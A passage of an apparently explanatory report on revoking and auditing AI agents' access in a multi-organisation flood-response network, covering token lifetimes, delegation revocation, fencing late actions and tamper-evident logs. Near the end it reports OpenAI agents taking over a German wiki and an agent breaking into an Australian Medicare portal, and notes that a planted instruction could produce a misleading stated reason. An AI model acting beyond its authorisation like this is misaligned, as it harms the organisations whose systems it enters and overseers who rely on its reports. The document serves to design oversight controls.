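If the county relies on expiry alone, the agent can keep its access for up to

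token lifetime + clock error

after the county revokes it. The clock error matters because the hospital's clock may run behind the county's. With a 15-minute token and clocks that differ by two minutes, the agent has up to 17 minutes. At one action a second, that is 17 × 60 = 1,020 actions. The agent also needs about 72 × 60 / 15 = 288 renewals during its stay.

| Token lifetime | Longest access after revocation | Actions at one a second | Renewals in 72 hours |
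|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 62 minutes | 3,720 | 72 |
| 15 minutes | 17 minutes | 1,020 | 288 |
| 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 420 | 864 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 180 | 4,320 |

Shortening token lifetimes brings diminishing returns. With a one-minute token, the clock error accounts for two of the three remaining minutes, so synchronising the clocks would help more than shortening the token again. Shorter lifetimes also require more renewals, any of which could fail during a flood. If the contractor runs ten instances of the agent, both the possible actions and the renewals increase tenfold.

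A token can also expire after a fixed number of actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this limit with other revocation methods in a simulation. One agent performed 100 actions per time step, and its access was revoked at the start. It completed 6,000 unauthorised actions with a token that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 with periodic status checks, 500 with a pushed signal that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a token limited to 50 actions. These results follow from the formulas because the agent worked at a constant speed.

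The advantage depends on that speed. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, where slower agents passed authority down three levels, pushed signals allowed an average of 15 unauthorised actions and a 60-action limit allowed 32. An action limit alone would also work badly for the logistics agent during a quiet period, because at one request an hour a 50-action token could last for two days. The county could set both limits, so a token expires after 15 minutes or 50 actions, whichever comes first.

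Parakhin also points out that such a limit restricts the number of actions but not the harm they do.

### Six hours without the county

Suppose the flood cuts the county's token service off from everyone else between 02:00 and 08:00. The agent renewed its token just before the cut and can still reach the hospital. When the token expires, the hospital's server can fail open (keep accepting the agent) or fail closed (refuse the agent until the server can reach the token service again).

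| Hospital's setting | If the county revokes access just after the cut | If the county still trusts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The agent keeps its access for up to six hours, or 21,600 actions | The work continues |
| Fail closed | The agent loses its access within 17 minutes | The agent cannot do legitimate work for about five and three-quarter hours |

The hospital cannot tell which column applies. A better protocol would not solve this because, as Liu and colleagues note, no protocol can deliver a revocation to an unreachable gateway. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for checking authority offline, has the same limit because a revocation takes effect only once the verifier has received it. Until then, only a short token lifetime can limit the exposure.

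Liu and colleagues do not recommend one setting for every system. In the flood network, the choice could depend on the resource. The hospital might fail open for the number of patients going to each shelter but fail closed for patients' names. An agent that read the numbers without authorisation would do limited harm, whereas a missing number could delay oxygen.

As a compromise, the hospital could accept an expired token offline for up to 100 more readings of the transfer counts. The hospital can enforce this limit without contacting the county, but only if its own server counts the readings. Two servers that cannot reach each other might each allow 100 readings.

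The hospital also keeps final control over its own data. A duty officer could telephone or radio the county and then extend or end the agent's access by hand. This requires software that lets a local officer override the missing renewal, and somebody has to set up that override before the flood.

### Which agents should lose access

Revocation gets harder when agents have delegated work to one another. Suppose the county authorises the logistics agent to use its planning data. The logistics agent passes this authority to a route planner and a dispatch agent. The utility separately authorises the same route planner, which also finds routes for its repair crews. The county knows the logistics agent from its admission, but the other two agents run on the charity's platform and do not appear in the county's records. The delegations are:

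- County → logistics agent
- Logistics agent → route planner
- Logistics agent → dispatch agent
- Utility → route planner

The county now withdraws its grant to the logistics agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint from August, give a definition of who should lose authority. Let G be the graph of all delegations, e the delegation that someone withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trust anchor. The agents that should lose authority are

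T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

where the backslash means "except for". In words, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation.

Before the withdrawal, chains reach all three agents. Afterwards, a chain still runs from the utility to the route planner, but none reaches the other two. The logistics and dispatch agents should therefore go, and the planner should stay. Simpler methods get this wrong:

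| Method | Agents removed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full cascade: remove the agent and everything below it | Logistics, planner, dispatch | Removes the planner, so the utility's crews lose their routes |
| County-only cascade: remove what the county's records show | Logistics | Misses the dispatch agent |
| VERA's definition | Logistics, dispatch | None |

The planner must, however, lose access to the county's shelter counts. It could read them only through the logistics agent, and the utility has no right to grant access to them. If the network drew one graph for all permissions, the planner would still count as authorised and might go on reading the shelter counts. Computing the result separately for each permission avoids this, because the planner has no chain left for shelter counts but still has the one from the utility for substation maps.

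When several delegations are withdrawn together, their effects need to be calculated jointly. Suppose the utility also withdraws its delegation, and both organisations had allowed the planner to send messages to drivers. Either delegation alone would be enough for the planner to keep that permission. A system that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately from the original graph and then combines the results would therefore let the planner keep it, even though both sources of authority are gone. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs. On average, it missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of the sets.

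### Proving who should lose access

In a coalition, the hospital should not have to take the county's word for who has lost authority. VERA lets it check the claim from signed evidence, without contacting a central server. For the case above, the hospital would check three things:

1. The planner still has a chain of signed, unrevoked delegations from a trust anchor. The utility's delegation is enough.
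2. Each removed agent comes with a signed list of every delegation it has accepted. Every entry must either be revoked or come from another removed agent. The logistics agent's list contains only the county's revoked delegation, and the dispatch agent's list contains only the logistics agent's.
3. A signed roster names every agent that had authority before. Each one must appear either among the survivors or among the removed agents, but not both.

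The proof is by contradiction. If the dispatch agent still had a valid chain, that chain would have to enter the removed group from outside through an unrevoked delegation. The lists contain no such delegation, so the chain cannot exist. The roster prevents anyone from leaving an agent out of the calculation.

The organisations that run the agents provide the signatures, so the proof fails if, for example, the charity signs a list that omits a delegation its dispatch agent has accepted. Someone also has to sign the roster for the whole network, which is awkward when no member is in charge.

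Liu and colleagues tested VERA mainly by running small workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. They recorded who delegated to whom, then replayed withdrawals of authority on those records. Of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 included an agent with more than one source of authority. Over 1,960 withdrawals, a full cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. The single-organisation cascade missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct removals crossed an organisational boundary.

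VERA was right every time, but the correct answers were based on VERA's own definition, which makes this result less impressive. It is more informative that its verifier rejected all 760 attempts to cheat by using an unauthorised signature or hiding a delegation. The verifier also checked a proof covering 2,000 agents in about half a second, so speed would not be an obstacle in a network with a few dozen.

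The workflows were controlled examples, and Liu and colleagues repeated each combination 20 times, so their 500 recordings amount to 25 independent cases. The cascades' error rates depend on how those workflows share agents and may be quite different in an emergency network. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so the hospital's calculation is correct only for the withdrawals the hospital has received.

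The definition assumes that one source of authority is enough. If a dispatch order needed approval from both the county and the hospital, withdrawing either approval should stop the order, and the network would need a different formula.

### Orders that outlast the agent

Even a correct list of agents does not account for work they have already started. Suppose the logistics agent reserves a truck and places a dispatch order in the charity's message queue, to go out at 06:00. At 05:30 the county withdraws its grant and receives three confirmations:

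- The charity's server acknowledges a request to cancel the task.
- The county's token service reports that the agent's token no longer works.
- The contractor reports that the agent's program has stopped.

At 06:00 the queue still sends the order, because it checked the agent's authority only when it accepted the message. The driver leaves even though all three confirmations were true.

In a September 2026 preprint, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang use a similar example to argue that even together, these confirmations do not prove that authority has ended. Acknowledging a cancellation does not stop work that another system has accepted. Cancelling a token does not affect a second credential derived from it. After a program exits, its messages, timers and reservations can remain elsewhere.

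Common agent protocols do not guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. *Airlock* (2026) compares how they handle cancellation. In A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, a server attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

Zhu and Wang's protocol aims to establish that a withdrawn grant can cause no further protected actions, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. In the flood network, it would work as follows:

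1. The county permanently records the end of its grant. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under it.
2. Every system that can carry out an action, such as the charity's message queue, installs a fence. This is a check at the last moment before an action takes effect, and it rejects anything that depends on the old grant.
3. Each system accounts for the tasks, credentials, reservations and messages that remain. Actions it accepted before its fence was in place get a signed receipt.
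4. The systems match every message sent under the old grant with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry. Otherwise two systems could both report that they have nothing left while a message is travelling between them.
5. Each system signs a certificate of its results, and a verifier combines them.

The verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means the old grant can have no further effect within the listed systems. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still active, such as the reserved truck. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing. If the charity's server does not reply, the result stays indeterminate however long the county waits.

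The route planner's unfinished work must be deliberately transferred to another authority before it can continue. Zhu and Wang allow this only if the new authority is current and sufficient by itself, and the task stays the same with no wider effects. The planner could finish a route for a repair crew under the utility's grant. It could not finish a delivery route that relies on the county's shelter counts, because the utility cannot authorise their use. Without this rule, the planner could keep acting on the county's withdrawn authority under the utility's name.

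Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 constructed cases. The late action went through in the two cases where the system only acknowledged a cancellation, and in the one case where it ended the grant but had no fence. When the system ended the grant and had a fence, it rejected the late action in two cases, and again after a restart and when an outdated process tried to act. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker reached the same results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

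These tests ran on a local system with harmless simulated actions and did not involve any real queue, cloud service or agent protocol. They support the claim that the fence itself stops a late action, because the compared cases used the same scheduled action. They do not show whether outside services could supply the required certificates. An old text-message gateway might have no way to install a fence or list its pending messages, and the verifier would then never reach "quiescent". The network would also need to list in advance every system through which an action could take effect.

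The members can use part of this idea without the full protocol. The county's dispatch system could check the agent's authority when it releases an order as well as when it accepts one. This would stop the county's own system from releasing queued orders after the 72 hours had ended. The charity could do the same with its message queue.

### What revocation cannot undo

Ending an agent's access does not delete the data it has already read. Parakhin gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records and still has them in its context after losing its credential. The logistics agent's copies could be in its working context, its long-term memory, the contractor's logs, the language model supplier's servers, and the notes it passed to the route planner. A suspended agent that later returns may still have all of these copies.

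Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks future reads, but that data an agent has stored need separate controls on their use and release. Nothing can recall information that has reached a recipient. A duty to delete copies is hard to enforce, so the hospital has more control before the agent reads anything. For example, it could restrict the agent to a server that the hospital runs and can erase.

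Revocation can also leave members unsure whether an agent's last request succeeded. If the agent orders a truck and the connection fails before the charity replies, revoking the agent's access stops it from trying again but does not show whether the order went through. Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the request and treat the truck as possibly taken until the charity confirms the outcome. Otherwise an officer might order a second truck that the network cannot spare.

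Recalling a truck that has already left is a new action that requires its own authority. The logistics agent has no authority after revocation, so a county officer has to contact the driver and find another way to supply the shelter expecting the delivery.

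## Audit across organisations

Suppose a supply truck arrives at a shelter that has already closed. The county wants to know whether the logistics agent made a mistake, and the charity wants to know who will pay for the wasted trip. To find out, the members need an audit trail, a record of who did what, under whose authority and when, which others can check. It has to serve several purposes:

- Logging means writing events down as they happen.
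- Attribution means connecting an event to a particular agent and to the organisation that runs it.
- Non-repudiation means having evidence, such as a digital signature, that stops a party from credibly denying its part.
- Accountability means that someone has to explain the event and accept the consequences.

If ten instances of an agent share one account, the organisations running the network can log every request and still be unable to tell which instance made it. A signature shows that someone used a contractor's key, but the contractor can claim that the key was stolen. Even if the contractor admits responsibility, it may face no consequences because no contract specifies any.

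### What a record has to contain

Attribution is harder for agents because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the agent that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human who delegated it, and to contest the action afterwards. They find that few documented deployments allow this reliably from end to end.

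For the truck, a full record would have eight fields:

| Field | Entry for the truck | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Instance c4, with its model and instructions | Contractor |
| Operator | The contractor, working for the charity | Charity |
| Delegation chain | County to charity to agent, and the coordinator on shift | County and charity |
| Policy version | County dispatch policy, version 12 | County |
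| Request | Order D-2291: send water to shelter S-14 | County |
| Data relied on | Shelter status, version 41 | Contractor |
| Decision | Permitted after an officer's approval | County |
| Effect | The driver found the shelter locked | Charity |

No single organisation can fill in the whole table, so someone has to assemble it from separate logs.

### One truck, four logs

In this invented case, the shelter is a sports hall that lost power during the night. The relevant entries are below, with times from each organisation's own clock.

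| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 02:03 | Power off at site 3307 |
| County | 02:12 | Shelter S-14 closed, status version 42 |
| County | 02:15 | Token T-60 submits order D-2291 for S-14 |
| County | 02:18 | Officer approves D-2291 under policy version 12, and the system releases it |
| Contractor | 02:16 | Instance c4 reads the status of loc_88: open, version 41 |
| Contractor | 02:22 | Instance c4 submits an order with token T-60 |
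| Charity | 01:19 | Job 518 accepted for "Sports Hall", county reference D-2291 |
| Charity | 02:02 | Driver reports "Sports Hall" locked |

At face value, the agent read "open" at 02:16, four minutes after the county had closed the shelter. Either the county's server was giving out old data or the contractor's log is wrong. An investigator can resolve this in four steps:

1. **Match the identifiers.** Token T-60 appears in both the contractor's and the county's logs, so instance c4 submitted D-2291. The charity noted the county's order number beside its own job number, which connects the order to the truck. A shared list of buildings shows that S-14, loc_88, site 3307 and "Sports Hall" are the same place.
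2. **Align the clocks.** The contractor recorded sending the order at 02:22, and the county recorded receiving it at 02:15. The contractor's clock was therefore about seven minutes fast. The charity's server was set to a time zone one hour behind.
3. **Correct the times.** The agent read the status at 02:09, three minutes before the shelter closed. The driver found the door locked at 03:02.
4. **Look for the gap.** The status was right when the agent read it and wrong when the county released the order nine minutes later. Policy version 12 required an officer's approval but no fresh check that the shelter was open.

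The seven minutes are an estimate because the message took time to arrive. Let θ be how far the contractor's clock is ahead of the county's, and d and d′ the travel times of a message to the county and of its reply. The contractor's timestamp minus the county's is θ − d for the message and θ + d′ for the reply, so θ lies between those two values. With delays of a few seconds, this is precise enough to show that the reading came first. The utility's log has no event in common with the others, so nobody can correct its timestamps or say exactly how long the county took to close the shelter after the power cut.

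The county could have avoided much of this work by logging reads as well as orders and changes. Timestamps from its own clock would then have shown that the read came before the closure.

The county's order number in the charity's log links job 518 to the county's order. Without that number, the entry would describe only a delivery to the sports hall. If a county officer had ordered a second load for the same hall that night, nobody could show which order had sent this truck. The token number links the contractor's records to the county's in the same way.

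If other fields were missing, the chain would still be complete, but the cause would be unclear. Without the status version, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent read "open" or read "closed" and ignored it. Without the policy version, a reviewer might consult the following week's rules, which include a check for closed shelters that the county has since added, and wrongly conclude that the enforcement point had failed.

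### Making changes to a log visible

After a costly mistake, each organisation has a reason to tidy up its own log. Tamper-evident logs use a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code. Changing the text changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry number i. If the county altered the time of approval in entry 3, h₃ would change, and so would every later code.

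The county could still recalculate all the later codes and present a new chain that looks consistent. To prevent this, the county has to give the latest code to other members at regular intervals. If the hospital and the charity receive one every ten minutes, the county can rewrite at most the entries from the last ten minutes unnoticed.

A Merkle tree combines the codes in pairs instead. With four entries, the code at the top is

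root = H( H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)) ).

The county can prove to the charity that e₃ is in the log by sending e₃ and two codes, H(e₄) and H(H(e₁), H(e₂)). The charity recalculates the root and compares it with the one it already has. A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n codes, or 20 for a million entries. With a simple chain, the charity would also have to see every later entry. A tree therefore suits a coalition better, because a member can prove one entry without revealing the rest of its log.

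These structures show that nobody has altered an entry since its code went out, which is less than people may assume:

- **The log may be incomplete.** An approval that an officer gave by telephone, and nobody wrote down, leaves no gap in the codes.
- **Members may have received different logs.** The county could maintain one version for the hospital and another for the charity. They would notice only if they compared roots.
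- **An entry may be false.** A wrong time or a made-up approval gets a valid code like any other text.
- **An agent's stated reason may not be its real one.** The contractor's log might contain "chose S-14 because its water stock was lowest". The code proves that this sentence existed at a certain time, not that the water stock determined the choice.

Booth and colleagues include verifiable logging of an agent's intent, as well as its actions, among NIST's open questions. Intent is harder to verify because the model produces its explanation the same way as its other text, and a planted instruction could have caused both the order and a harmless-sounding reason for it. An investigator could test the explanation by rerunning the agent several times with a higher stock figure for S-14. If the agent still chose that shelter every time, the stated reason would look doubtful. This test works only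 if the same model, instructions and data are still available.

The best way to check that an audit log is complete is to compare it with a record that someone else holds. In 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had stayed quiet about this for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The public learned the details because the wiki's host had an edit history that OpenAI did not control.

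### Can audit replace restriction?

If the members can reconstruct what an agent did, they could perhaps let it read whatever it asks for during the flood and check its conduct afterwards. Emergency overrides already do this for exceptional requests. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that hospitals find this appealing because care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules. Clinicians have to be able to bypass access control in an emergency, when having the information matters more than privacy.

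As a general argument against prior restriction, this needs four premises:

1. The system records every misuse.
2. Someone reviews the records and recognises the misuse.
3. The review comes while it is still possible to prevent or repair the harm.
4. The prospect of sanctions deters most misuse in the first place.

Hospital logs are a good test because hospital staff have used overrides in their daily work. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records, where overrides of the normal rules were widely available. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The system recorded the overrides, as premise 1 requires. But a reviewer cannot treat an override as a warning sign when it is an ordinary part of the job, which undermines premise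 2.

Magnussen and Stavik reached a similar result to Røstad and Edsberg in a Norwegian master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*. They found that emergency access could override nearly every security measure in the role-based systems they studied, and that staff relied on it extensively. In their simulation of reviewing the resulting logs, a complete audit was not feasible at a large hospital, and checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. The simulation used an invented hospital, so it is weaker evidence than real logs would be.

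The flood network would meet the same difficulty sooner. Suppose the agent invokes 2,000 overrides in its 72 hours and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. The full review takes 100 hours. Checking a random 5% takes only five hours, but if ten of the 2,000 cases were misuse, the chance of missing all ten is about

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The best reply to the hospital studies is that software could check every entry. An agent's records may suit this better than a nurse's, because the agent can attach a structured reason and the data version to each request. However, software can recognise misuse only by applying a rule, and if the rule is clear enough to apply afterwards, the enforcement point could usually have applied it before granting access. Later review is most useful when the decisive fact becomes known only after access. For example, an agent might open a convoy's patient list at dawn,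 and the hospital might learn only at noon that the convoy was never going to the agent's shelter.

Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the kind of harm. A reviewer who checks truck reservations every hour can cancel the bad ones, but no review can retrieve patient names already sent to an outside server. If reviews are daily, an agent that makes one request a second makes 86,400 requests between reviews.

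Premise 4 fails for the agent itself, which has no job or reputation to lose. It can hold for the contractor, because sanctions give the contractor a reason to test and monitor the agent. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of misuse from q₀ to q₁. If p is the probability that the members detect misuse and trace it to the contractor, and F is the penalty, the precaution pays when

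(q₀ − q₁) × p × F > c.

If the penalty is 500,000 and the chance of detection is 50%, the contractor would spend up to 0.06 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 15,000 to reduce misuse from 10% to 4%. If poor logs reduced the chance of detection to 10%, it would spend at most 3,000. Deterrence therefore depends on the earlier premises, and a network with weak logs and no reviewers cannot make up for those weaknesses by threatening large penalties.

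The contractor also decides on its precautions before the flood, so the prospect of a penalty can lead it to supply a better agent but does not restrain what the agent does during the response. Audit can reasonably replace access restrictions only for actions that a reviewer can catch and reverse within an hour.

### Notice between organisations: the Medicare portal

Audit across organisations also requires an organisation that discovers a problem to tell the organisation affected. This can be slow, as a case from Australia shows. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. The agent broke into the portal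 and read internal files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the access | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 84 |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency tells Australia's signals directorate | 15 September | 89 |
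| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 93 |

The first three dates and the report to the signals directorate come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age, which worked from emails and messages tabled in parliament, dates the access to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's internal report to no later than 12 August.

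Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI had the evidence in its records but found it only in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had failed to detect the breach and that the prime minister promised to investigate why. Premise 1 therefore held, but premise 2 failed during those 54 days.

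ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that its chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry the company had learned it was better to inform others even with partial information. The notice eventually went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The agency then needed more days to confirm the flaw and alert the rest of the government.

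Organisations other than AI companies can also be slow to give notice. Services Australia reported 165 of its data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, 117 of them 50 or more days after it knew of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 30 days were relatively quick by that measure, but the comparison is loose because Services Australia was notifying a regulator, while OpenAI was notifying the organisation whose system the agent had entered.

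In the flood network, 84 days would be 28 times the length of the agent's stay. The members can improve on this because, unlike OpenAI and Services Australia, they can agree on terms before the agent starts work. The terms could require the contractor to phone a named duty officer within an hour of suspecting misuse, say what it knows, and correct the details later. Some of those calls would be false alarms, which would take up a busy officer's time.

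Members should also tell one another when they refuse an agent's request. The Australian agent failed at one institution before it succeeded at the next. If the hospital refuses the logistics agent 40 times in ten minutes, the utility would benefit from knowing, because it otherwise sees only the agent's first request for a substation map.

So far, the case offers little support for premise 4. Federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a secondary account, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November the government announced plans for mandatory incident reports, a regulator that can enforce significant penalties, and possibly an offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps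 to prevent their models from causing harm. These are still proposals, with no start date or draft law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Fines may not deter the largest AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks it almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking for it, and heavier penalties give an operator a reason not to search its own logs. The Australian review therefore suggested exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. The flood network could charge the contractor less for misuse it reports within the hour than for misuse the county discovers.

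The members also need a right to see the contractor's records. A follow-up letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that the company had not answered. They include how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. A relief charity should put the right to such counts in the contract, since a congressman had not obtained them by asking.

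### Full logs and private data

The record that best explains an agent's action is also the most intrusive. If the "data relied on" field contained the whole patient transfer list, every auditor who opened the log would see that list. The utility has a similar concern because a complete log of map requests would show which substations serve the shelters.

Under an ASTM health-care standard, patients have a right to know who has accessed their information and what happened during that access. The standard also requires disclosure of any access to the audit log, including access by lawyers and risk managers. The audit log therefore needs its own access rules and a record of who has accessed it.

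Members can reduce the conflict by recording references instead of contents. The shared log would show that the agent read version 41 of a record, and the hospital would store version 41 on its own server. A reference can still reveal information, as the order for dialysis supplies did about the Mill Lane patient.

Replacing a patient number with its hash does not hide the number, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match. The hospital can instead log H(r, patient number), where r is a long random value that only the hospital holds. This also resolves the technical conflict between keeping a tamper-evident log and deleting personal data. To delete a patient's entry, the hospital destroys r and the record behind the entry, and the log's chain of codes remains valid. After that, nobody can prove whose record the agent read, so the hospital has to wait until the patient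 no longer has any use for that proof.

### Who keeps the logs once the network dissolves

When one member leaves a coalition, it takes its own resources and leaves the joint ones behind. That rule doesn't settle who keeps the joint resources when all the members leave at once. This matters for audit because disputes may start only after the flood is over. In the Medicare case, the emails and messages that explain the delays became public on 23 November, five months after the access.

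The simplest arrangement is for each organisation to store its own logs for an agreed period. The members have already exchanged codes that would reveal later changes to the logs. But the reconstruction of the truck's journey needed three of the four logs, and it would fail if one of those three were deleted early. The county could hold copies of all the logs, but it is a party to the dispute because its own policy lacked the check for closed shelters. An outside custodian, such as a public archive, would have no stake in the dispute but would hold a large collection of sensitive data. The members could encrypt the collection and divide the key so that opening it takes any three of the four members.

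Whoever keeps the logs for an audit also needs the public keys for checking signatures, the old versions of the policies, the shared list of buildings and the messages used to align the clocks. A reviewer who wants to test the agent's stated reasons would need access to the same model, which its supplier may have withdrawn by then.

The contractor's records are the most likely to disappear, because the contractor is not a member of the network and its job ends after 72 hours. They are also the only records that show which data the agent relied on. The charity could require a complete copy, including the codes, before making the final payment.
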